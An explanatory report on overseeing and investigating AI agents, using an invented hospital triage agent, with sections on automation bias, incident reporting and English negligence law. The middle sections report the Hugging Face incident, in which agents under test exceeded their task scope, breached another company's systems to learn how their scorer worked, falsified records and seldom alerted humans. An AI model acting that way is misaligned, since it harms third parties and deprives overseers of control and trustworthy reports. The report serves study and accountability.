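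A warning signal may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT available. In three cases, the advice contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three different AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so either might account for most of the gain. At the hospital, a traffic light would flag the note's influence only if the rating models were given the file and did not share the agent's fault.

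### Who has to deal with automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act mentions, and that it appears only among the developer's duties, not in the provision on the deployer's overseers. Yet many of its causes depend on the deployer. The product company controls the screen and the instructions, but the hospital determines how many nurses work on a Saturday night, how tired they are and what happens to one who overrules the agent too often.

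The two lawyers propose reading the provisions together, so that each party must address the causes it controls. This seems sensible, but no court has tested it because the duties do not yet apply. The product company could already help by including a maximum workload in the measures that Article 14 lets it specify for the hospital.

They also worry that developers will treat "awareness" as just displaying a notice, which they think would not be enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The trial in Pakistan supports this view, since physicians with 20 hours of training still followed bad advice. Making overseers too distrustful is also a risk, because they may overrule the system when it is right.

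Enforcement will be difficult. If the nurse confirms a wrong ranking, one decision can rarely show whether she deferred to the agent or reached the same conclusion herself. A court would probably have to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the times recorded for many decisions. In some fields, such as hiring, people may not agree on what the right decision would have been.

A nurse's confirmation may not make the ranking a human decision in law. In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated score, even though a person had formal power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

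They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require it because of the cost. Testing the arrangement in one emergency department need not cost much.

### A test for the overseer

The hospital can test its nurses on past cases without risk to patients. The figures below assume that the nurses respond to the monitor described earlier, which raises 1,150 alarms a year, 160 of them correct.

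1. A panel of doctors agrees on the right ranking for each past case from the full file.
2. The hospital prepares sessions of 36 alarms, of which five concern wrong rankings and 31 concern correct ones. This is about the proportion that nurses meet in real use. Some of the errors should be visible in the agent's explanation, such as an ignored blood-pressure reading, and others should come from the note.
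3. Twenty nurses each complete one session at five minutes per alarm and another, with different cases, at two minutes per alarm with interruptions. Half of them start with the busy session. They know that the hospital is evaluating the system, but not what it is counting.
4. The hospital counts the wrong rankings that the nurses put right and the correct rankings that they changed.
5. It repeats the test with new cases a few months later, and whenever the agent, the screen or the staffing changes.

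Here are some invented results:

| | Five minutes per alarm | Two minutes per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rankings put right, out of 100 | 70 | 45 |
| Correct rankings changed, out of 620 | 12 (2%) | 31 (5%) |

The second row is necessary because a nurse who moved every patient up the queue would correct every ranking that was too low, but would also make patients in danger wait behind people with sprained ankles. Even with 100 errors in each condition, the true catch rate at five minutes could plausibly be from about 60 to 80 per cent, so a hospital that tested only three or four nurses would learn very little. The exercise takes 84 hours of nursing time.

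Tests of human oversight have to include workload, because research has not established how much it matters in general. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, notes that earlier experiments found conflicting effects of time pressure, which may depend on the task.

The same paper describes how to separate automation bias from lack of skill by counting the cases where a person first judges correctly and then follows wrong advice. In an extra session, the nurses could rank each patient before seeing the agent's ranking. Suppose they judged 80 of 100 difficult patients correctly on their own, then switched to the agent's wrong answer for 20 of those 80. Automation bias would account for those 20 errors, and better training in triage might prevent some of the others. The hospital shouldn't use this session to estimate the ordinary catch rate, since judging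 first probably makes people defer less to the agent.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results show why the timing of a repeat test matters. Their participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs had done. But the alertness that follows a visible failure seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 out of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after a failure, but only 1 out of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The 1 out of 11 comes from only six people, but a hospital that retested its nurses the morning after giving them their results could easily overestimate how well they catch errors.

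### What the nurse's time achieves

With five minutes per alarm and a catch rate of 70 per cent, a year of oversight looks like this:

- time spent = 1,150 × 5 minutes = 5,750 minutes ≈ 96 hours
- rankings put right = 160 × 0.70 = 112
- share of all affected rankings = 112 ÷ 200 = 56%

The nurses spend about 51 minutes for each ranking they correct, which is worthwhile if it prevents even a few injuries. Without a monitor, spending five minutes on every ranking would take about 1,667 hours.

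The monitor raised no alarm for 40 of the 88 affected patients who remain in the wrong place in the ranking. A nurse reviewed the other 48 but did not move them. Unless the monitor improved, even a perfect nurse could correct only 80 per cent of the affected rankings. Limiting reviews to two minutes per alarm would save 58 hours of nurses' time a year, but nurses would correct only 72 of the affected rankings (36 per cent) and would wrongly change about 50 correct ones instead of about 19.

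A catch rate of 70 per cent may be optimistic. If the nurses caught only 39 per cent, the rate Dissanayake and colleagues measured for hidden defects, they would correct about 63 rankings, fewer than a third. An alarm should help, because the programmers readily noticed defects when a check visibly failed. But six in seven of the hospital's alarms are false, and nurses may learn to expect a false alarm.

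The quarterly review could do more than the alarms. If reviewers identified the note as the cause, the product company could stop passing such remarks to the agent, and nurses would no longer have to catch the note's effects one patient at a time.

### The person who takes the blame

Some critics argue that a human in the loop mainly gives everyone else somebody to blame. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* describes the case of Angela Lipps. Police arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 after facial recognition software linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent more than five months in jail. The software's manufacturer said trained police had to corroborate any match independently. The police admitted "a few errors", including reliance on a partner agency's AI tools. Vagle argues that such tools can become a way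 for police to avoid accountability.

The hospital's suppliers could make much the same argument as the software's manufacturer. They would say that the nurse confirmed the ranking and that the instructions told her to use her own judgement.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, defend making a person answerable. An AI system can't be liable, compensate a victim or fear the consequences of a mistake, so the law needs a person who can justify the decision. They accept that the Act only partly supports this aim, since it has no provisions on how an organisation should arrange oversight or how long it should last.

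Their argument is persuasive when the overseer has a fair chance of catching the error. People can be a real safeguard. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the assistant was wrong. A nurse with the full file and five minutes also has a fair chance. It is much harder to defend blaming a nurse like the one who confirmed the ranking of the patient with the rash, who had 46 seconds and an explanation that left out the note.

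Test results would help to tell these situations apart. Suppose the hospital's managers knew that nurses caught 70 per cent of errors when they had five minutes per alarm and 45 per cent when they had two, and still planned shifts around two minutes. The managers would then be partly responsible for the missed errors, whatever the nurse's liability in negligence. If nurses with plenty of time still couldn't detect the note's influence because the screen never showed it, the design would be at fault. The hospital should therefore keep all its test results, including the embarrassing ones, and the staffing records for each shift.

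## How to investigate after an AI agent has caused harm

After the patient's injury, the hospital has one ranking to explain, and the evidence soon begins to disappear. Staff update the patient's file, the product company may correct the agent's instructions, and people forget details. Investigators should work in roughly this order:

1. Preserve the trace, the patient's file as the agent received it, and the exact version of the model and its instructions.
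2. Build a timeline from the action logs.
3. Set the chain of thought beside the timeline and mark where they differ.
4. Rerun the case many times, changing one fact at a time.
5. Interview the people involved.
6. State what the evidence cannot establish.

The nurse should write down what she remembers on the first day, but a full interview is more useful once the investigators have a timeline to ask her about.

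### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company reconstructed more than 17,000 records of the agents' activity but did not know which model was behind them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contacted law enforcement and disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

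OpenAI then ran its own inquiry. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the security company CrowdStrike among the outside advisers who checked the key findings. Separately, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied how the agents had behaved and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

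OpenAI and the investigating team agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's own account, reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June and that on-call staff let the evaluation continue. The independent report doesn't assess this because OpenAI's safeguards were outside its scope. Readers of an incident report should check its scope first, because the report may omit problems the investigators weren't asked to examine.

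### Preserving the evidence

The team had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack.

At first the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way is useful for studying the attackers but is a poor basis for estimating how many agents stayed out. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which it had already provided, by searching for agents that had used the main message board. To test how complete these were, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the run that had produced each one. METR estimates that the transcripts contain a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the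 board.

Some evidence was lost on 6 July, when OpenAI erased agents' earlier messages during a security repair. The team saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI didn't copy the later messages until 20 July, a week after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, so agents may have been able to alter them first. METR considers this unlikely but can't rule it out. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained records that agents had falsified. The examples the team found were small, obvious tests, but careful falsification would have been harder to spot.

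OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the team couldn't query the model or rerun an agent with one fact changed.

On the day of the injury, the hospital should write to the product company and the model developer, asking them to save the raw chain of thought and keep the exact version of the agent available for testing, even if the hospital stops using the agent for patients. The hospital should also copy its own logs before anyone repairs anything.

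### Setting the reasoning beside the timeline

OpenAI's transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The team estimated the missing times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The hospital should have exact times in its audit trail. Here is an invented record of the injured patient's night.

| Time | What the logs record | What the chain of thought mentions |
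|---|---|---|
| 21:40:31 | Agent opens the complaint: "stomach pain since noon" | Pain, described as moderate |
| 21:40:33 | Agent opens the vital signs: pulse 92, temperature 37.4°C | Both, described as normal |
| 21:40:35 | Agent opens past visits; the page includes "attends often" | Nothing |
| 21:40:41 | Agent requests "non-urgent" | "Non-urgent" |
| 21:41:20 | Nurse confirms the ranking | |
| 00:50:00 | Nurse finds the patient seriously ill | |

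The agent received the note and wrote nothing about it, so the note is worth testing. The timeline also raises questions unrelated to the agent's reasoning, because the nurse confirmed the ranking after 39 seconds and the logs record no further check on the patient for more than three hours.

### What the agents were trying to do

In the Hugging Face case, the agents' chains of thought changed the explanation of the attack. Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and had to use one specified flaw to retrieve data from a practice target. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be beaten that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

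METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer, the program that would grade them, worked. Someone who saw only that they had obtained private data might have concluded that they were trying to steal the answers. An AI model labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or earlier records for about 30 per cent.

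Many agents wrote that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up that check, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out. Investigators would not have found this mistaken belief in an action log, and the attack is hard to understand without it.

In their chains of thought, agents also recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. At least one agent refused to join. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

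This was long, planned work, the kind where a chain of thought is most likely to be informative. The percentages are less reliable than the general finding, because the team had no time to check the labels in detail. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The analyst missed a large amount of data for one draft chart, and elsewhere did not make clear that an agent's disguised change to a Hugging Face project was malicious. The team couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

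Although these transcripts are valuable in hindsight, a monitor might not have stopped the attack. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting a problem in a single run is different from raising a useful alarm across millions of them.

### Rerunning the injured patient's case

If the right version is still available, the hospital's investigators can do the experiment that was impossible with OpenAI's research model. Suppose they run the agent 100 times on the stored file and 100 times on the same file without the words "attends often". The agent ranks the patient as non-urgent 58 times with the note and 31 times without it:

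- extra low rankings with the note = 58 − 31 = 27
- chance that the note caused a given low ranking ≥ 27 ÷ 58 ≈ 47%

To see why this is a minimum, imagine that each run with the note has a twin without it, in which everything else, including chance, is the same. Some pairs are low both ways and some are low only with the note. There may also be pairs that are low only without it, because the note moved the patient up the queue. The totals of 58 and 31 require that:

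- pairs low only with the note = 27 + pairs low only without it

If the note never moves this patient up the queue, the last number is zero and the chance is exactly 47 per cent. This assumption, which statisticians call monotonicity, is plausible here but not certain, since the note might occasionally prompt the agent to look at old records and find a heart condition. If the note moved the patient up in 10 of the 100 pairs, it would be responsible for 37 of the 58 low rankings, or 64 per cent. If it did so in 31 pairs, it would be responsible for all 58. The investigators never see the twins, so they can't tell from the totals which of these possibilities is true.

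The minimum is uncertain. With 100 runs of each version, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 62 per cent through chance alone. If the rates stayed the same, a thousand runs of each would narrow this range to about 41 to 52 per cent, which still includes the 50 per cent threshold used in many civil cases.

The investigators should also replace the note with a harmless remark, such as "address confirmed", to check that the result wasn't caused simply by editing the file. They should remove other facts too, one at a time, so that they don't settle on the first cause they suspect.

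However many times investigators rerun the agent, each run is a new decision by the same system, not a replay of the one it made on the night of the injury. The agent ranked the patient once, partly through random word choices that the hospital's records do not contain. Even if someone had saved the random numbers, deleting the note would change the text the model was working from, so the same numbers could lead to different words. Similarly, throwing a loaded die 100 times can show that it is loaded, but not whether the weight caused one particular six. The reruns also leave out the nurse and can't show whether earlier treatment would have prevented the injury.

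### Interviews and remaining doubts

The team at OpenAI spoke to nine researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data. The hospital's investigators should ask the nurse what was on her screen, what else she was doing at 21:41, and how often she had changed the agent's rankings before. They should ask the product company whether the agent's instructions mention past visits and whether anything changed that week. They can also question the agent, but a new run has no memory of that night, so its answer is at most a lead to test.

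The final report should list what the investigators don't know. METR, for example, says it does not know why a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR also discloses pressures on its work. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from raw chains of thought, although the private version contained more than 100. METR judged that no important information was missing except where the report said so. It also admits that its wish not to deter companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

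At the hospital, the investigators could report that the note made a non-urgent ranking considerably more likely and probably accounts for about half or more of such rankings for this patient's file, but they could not say that it determined the ranking that night.

### Inquiries at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic began by searching for incidents it might have missed. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six problem runs in three incidents, the earliest from April. That is about one run in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including one. The UK AI Security Institute also published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber tests, which METR refers to when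 noting that other companies' agents had set up improvised message boards too.

The hospital needs a search like Anthropic's as well as a close study of one case. If the note affected the injured patient, it may have affected others who waited too long but recovered, and nobody would have reported those cases.

### Who must report an incident, and how soon

The EU and California require some developers to report incidents, often before an investigation can be complete.

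| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Developer of a high-risk system, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
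| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty for high-risk systems as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns. The duty covers serious harm to a person's health, including harm caused indirectly, so the nurse's confirmation would not by itself exempt the injury. The developer must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. A product company that waited for a thousand reruns to settle whether the figure was 47 or 51 per cent could easily miss the deadline. Before informing the authorities, the developer also may not alter the system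 in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

The hospital would have to tell the product company immediately, and then the authority. Like the other high-risk duties, these reporting duties start only in December 2027. If the agent is also a medical device, medical device law governs most of the reporting. The hospital should not rely on the company's account alone. IAPP argues that although a supplier can describe what happened in its own environment, the deployer must document what happened in the deployer's environment.

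SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An ordinary triage error would not qualify. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, so whether it qualified probably depends on the deception provision.

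People can disagree about what "without undue delay" requires. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission about a German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring, but the Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission's spokesperson said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the planned measures. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report from the developer of a general-purpose model as an admission of wrongdoing, though companies may fear that a report will count against them.

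### The Commission and the research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their summer incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

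The Commission may first have to establish that the Act applies. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Küsters concludes that, for this reason, the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting rules. That reading fits the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release.

The exemption fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, points out that this model was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. Only about 5 per cent of the agents ran on it, but the exemption's wording does not depend on how many agents used a released model. OpenAI could still argue that this use was testing.

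Whether the Act applies to the research model depends largely on whether a company puts a model into service by using it internally. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system, even if only its own staff use it. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption covered models that break out of a test.

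Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. His argument has some support in the Act, which excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. However, that exclusion seems to have been written for planned trials, and OpenAI had planned a contained test. A hospital that tested the triage agent on patients before buying it would have a much weaker claim to the exemption.

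## Who is liable under negligence, contract and agency law

The injured patient cannot sue the triage agent. Solicitors Journal explains that in most jurisdictions, only a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises as a person can owe duties or pay damages. Any compensation must therefore come from the nurse, the hospital, the product company or the model developer.

These parties can agree by contract how to share a loss, but the patient has no contract with either company. The patient's main way to claim compensation is through negligence, the law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. The EU AI Act leaves most questions of compensation to other laws. The most complete account of how negligence applies to AI concerns England and Wales, so this example assumes the injury happened in a National Health Service (NHS) hospital there.

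### What the patient has to prove

The defendant must have owed the patient a duty of care, as the nurse and the hospital clearly did. A software company's duty is less certain, and may depend on whether it should have known that its product would make harmful errors that staff would struggle to spot. If the agent's reasoning never mentions the note, the company can argue that it had no way of knowing.

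The defendant must also have breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have in the same position. The patient has to name something the defendant should have done, such as testing the agent with and without the note. Opaque reasoning makes a breach harder to prove, because an explanation that sounds sensible can mislead even a careful nurse.

The patient must prove that the breach caused the injury. Courts usually require the patient to show, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach. Since the agent's written reasons may omit the real cause of its decision, the parties will probably need experts to rerun the agent on the patient's case.

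Harm of this kind must also have been foreseeable. The product company might argue that nobody could have predicted the effect of two words in a file. The patient could reply that any triage product will sometimes rank a sick person too low, whatever the reason.

### The UK legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026. The 130-page statement covers unintended harm. Six drafters wrote it in consultation with a wider group of experts.

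The taskforce's statement does not bind any court, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes its warning that it "is not intended to be legal advice". Judges may still follow it. Whittaker, who was a member of the expert group, points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

The statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that the relationship between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque, and the user has limited control over the output. The triage agent fits this definition because it can rank the same file differently on different runs, the reasons it gives leave out the note, and the nurse can reject a ranking but cannot control how the agent arrives at it.

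The taskforce concludes that existing English law can deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. Its job includes promoting the use of English law, which gave it some incentive to be confident, and very few cases have tested the conclusion. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce concedes in its statement that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops further.

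### What the hospital answers for

An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence at work, which means it must pay even if it did nothing wrong. Vicarious liability requires a person who committed the wrong, and the agent is not a person, so the statement concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for it. The hospital is still vicariously liable for the nurse if she was negligent in confirming the ranking.

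The hospital also owes its patients a non-delegable duty, which it keeps even when it gives the work to somebody else. In the statement's example, an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that diagnosis is part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide. The same reasoning should apply to triage.

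Lawyers describe the scope of this duty differently. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the statement makes the hospital liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI, and A&O Shearman agrees. But Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, cite the Supreme Court's 2013 decision in *Woodland*, under which an organisation with a non-delegable duty is liable for its contractor's negligence. On that reading, the hospital cannot defend itself by showing that it took care, but the patient still has to show that somebody was careless. If no reasonable company would have thought to test for the note, the patient might recover nothing. A court that held the hospital liable for any defect in the tool would be going further than *Woodland*.

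A hospital that has to pay can claim a contribution from the product company under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, unless their contract limits or excludes that right.

### The nurse, and professionals who don't use AI

Under the *Bolam* test, English courts judge clinicians by whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support what they did. That opinion must also withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific".

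According to the statement, professionals are likely to be negligent if they fail to oversee an AI system's output or use a system they don't understand well enough. The nurse confirmed the injured patient's ranking after 39 seconds, which looks negligent, but she may have met the standard of care if other responsible triage nurses would have accepted the same screen under the same workload. The fault could then lie with the hospital for its staffing or with the product company for the screen.

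Fotheringham and Smith are less hopeful for clinicians. In *Accidental injustice*, they think English negligence law is likely to hold clinicians solely negligent for harm from faulty software, even though the software contributes to the decision. The non-delegable duty gives patients another party to sue, but a court could still find the nurse negligent. Her employer would normally pay the damages, but the finding could harm her career.

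Professionals can also be negligent for not using AI. The statement gives the example of a radiologist who fails to use a reasonably priced system that is highly effective at finding tumours. Mills & Reeve also gives the examples of an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud in a very large number of similar transactions, and a solicitor who doesn't advise a client to consider it for reviewing large volumes of documents. In each case, the patient or client would have to show that competent members of the profession would have used the tool. A hospital that kept manual triage in 2026 would probably face little risk of liability unless triage agents had become both clearly better and widely used.

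### The companies behind the agent

The product company is more exposed to liability than the model developer. It built its tool specifically to rank patients, so it can hardly say that it did not expect hospitals to use it that way. Mandagere reports that such a company may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and difficult for clinicians to detect. The note's hidden influence fits that description well.

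A company that issues updates to deal with known risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman calls this somewhat surprising, since it could discourage companies from fixing faults. But it thinks the risks of leaving a known fault unfixed probably outweigh this disincentive, because the company may breach a duty it already has and makes an injury more likely.

A general-purpose model can be used in so many fields that its developer may not foresee a particular use. According to the statement, such developers are unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. However, emergency triage is not a very surprising use of a language model, so the developer would have a stronger argument that the product company was responsible for testing the agent on patient files. The developer's position would be weaker if it had advertised the model for triage.

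Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that developers or deployers are highly likely to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". When an outsider deliberately misuses the AI, the statement compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which is not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone. Liability for misuse is more likely if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse.

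Contracts then determine how the companies and the hospital share the cost. Suppose the hospital owes the patient £1 million. Its contract lets it recover up to £600,000 from the product company, whose own contract with the model developer limits recovery to £50,000. If both limits apply in full, the hospital bears £400,000, the product company £550,000 and the model developer £50,000. A&O Shearman calls companies in the product company's position the "squeezed middle", because they may owe their customers more than they can recover from their suppliers.

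A defendant may also plead contributory negligence when the injured person was partly at fault. The statement's example is a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the rule that this defence "can reduce but not extinguish liability for harm". The injured patient never saw the agent's output, so had no chance to question it. But if the patient had ignored a clear instruction to report worsening pain, a court might reduce the £1 million by, for example, a fifth.

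### Why a 47 per cent chance is not enough

The investigators estimated from their reruns that there was at least a 47 per cent chance that the note caused the low ranking. If the patient cannot prove a higher figure than 47 per cent, the claim against the product company fails, because it is less likely than not that the note made the difference. The claim fails even if the company was negligent in letting the note reach the agent, and doctors agree that the patient should have ranked higher and that prompt treatment would have prevented the injury.

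In injury cases, English courts do not normally award damages in proportion to the probability of causation, so the patient would get the full £1 million at 51 per cent but nothing at 47. The agent ranked the patient as non-urgent in 31 of 100 runs without the note. To pass the test by this calculation, the note would have had to more than double that number, to above 62. The patient's experts could point out that 47 per cent is a minimum, but they would need further evidence that the true figure is above 50.

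The claim about the nurse's workload has a similar problem. In the hospital's invented tests, nurses missed 55 of 100 wrong rankings when they had two minutes per alarm and 30 when they had five. More time would therefore have prevented at least 25 of the 55 misses, or about 45 per cent. If the hospital was negligent only in giving nurses too little time, the patient could lose this claim too.

The non-delegable duty could change the result by making the hospital answer for both faults. A court would then ask what would have happened if the product company and the hospital had both taken reasonable care. Out of 100 low rankings like this one that a hurried nurse confirmed:

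- avoided by removing the note = 47
- still too low without the note = 100 − 47 = 53
- put right by a nurse with more time ≈ 53 × 0.45 ≈ 24
- avoided by removing both faults ≈ 47 + 24 = 71

At 71 per cent, the patient would win. The calculation assumes that the test results apply to this patient, that extra time helps as much with errors the note did not cause, and that both faults were negligent. If only the product company was negligent, the chance would stay at 47 per cent even if the hospital were liable for that negligence.

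The patient might have an easier claim that doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. The logs record no further check on the patient for more than three hours. If a responsible nurse would have checked the patient again after an hour and probably seen the decline, the hospital could be liable whether or not the note affected the ranking.

### When courts relax the test

*Material contribution to damage* helps when several wrongdoers together cause a harm and each can say that the harm would have happened without its own fault. Suppose the product company, the hospital and an outside laboratory each negligently add an hour to the patient's wait, and lasting damage begins after 90 minutes of extra delay. If any one of them had not been negligent, the patient would still have waited two extra hours and suffered the damage. None of the three would therefore be liable under the "but for" test.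 A court can instead ask whether each one materially contributed to the damage.

The statement finds "no reason in principle" why this approach cannot apply to AI, and gives the example of two waste plants, one run by an AI system, that together pollute a river. But the patient must still prove that each defendant contributed. The doctrine does not help the patient if it is only 47 per cent likely that the note delayed treatment at all.

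An exception from *Fairchild* comes closer. Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and it was scientifically impossible to establish which exposure had caused a worker's cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer's breach to have materially increased the risk. The note raised the risk of a low ranking from 31 to 58 per cent, but reruns cannot establish what effect it had on the night of the injury. The taskforce suggests that AI's "black box" nature might lead a court to approach causation differently.

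The product company could argue with some force that *Fairchild* is different. The workers' cancer in that case came from asbestos, and the uncertainty was about which exposure had caused it. The triage agent could have ranked this patient as non-urgent by chance, without the note and possibly without anyone's negligence. A court might well refuse to extend the exception to every system that behaves partly at random, because proof of risk would then replace proof of causation in a great many cases.

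In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company*, the Court of Appeal said that a court should judge a claimant's evidence benevolently if the defendant's breach of duty has made proof difficult. The taskforce suggests doing the same where an application developer should have recorded certain inputs but did not. If the product company had failed to keep the patient's file as the agent received it, nobody could have done the reruns, and the court might have accepted much weaker evidence about the note. The principle helps the patient less when the records are complete and the remaining doubt comes from chance.

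### Courts and legislation in North America

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and the Canadian tribunal rejected the argument, according to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*. The decision does not bind courts in the United States, and the dispute was a simple case of misleading a consumer. It still illustrates how little sympathy a company can expect when it blames its own chatbot.

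California has enacted a similar rule. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the state's labour unions supported the bill, AB 316, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology group TechNet opposed it.

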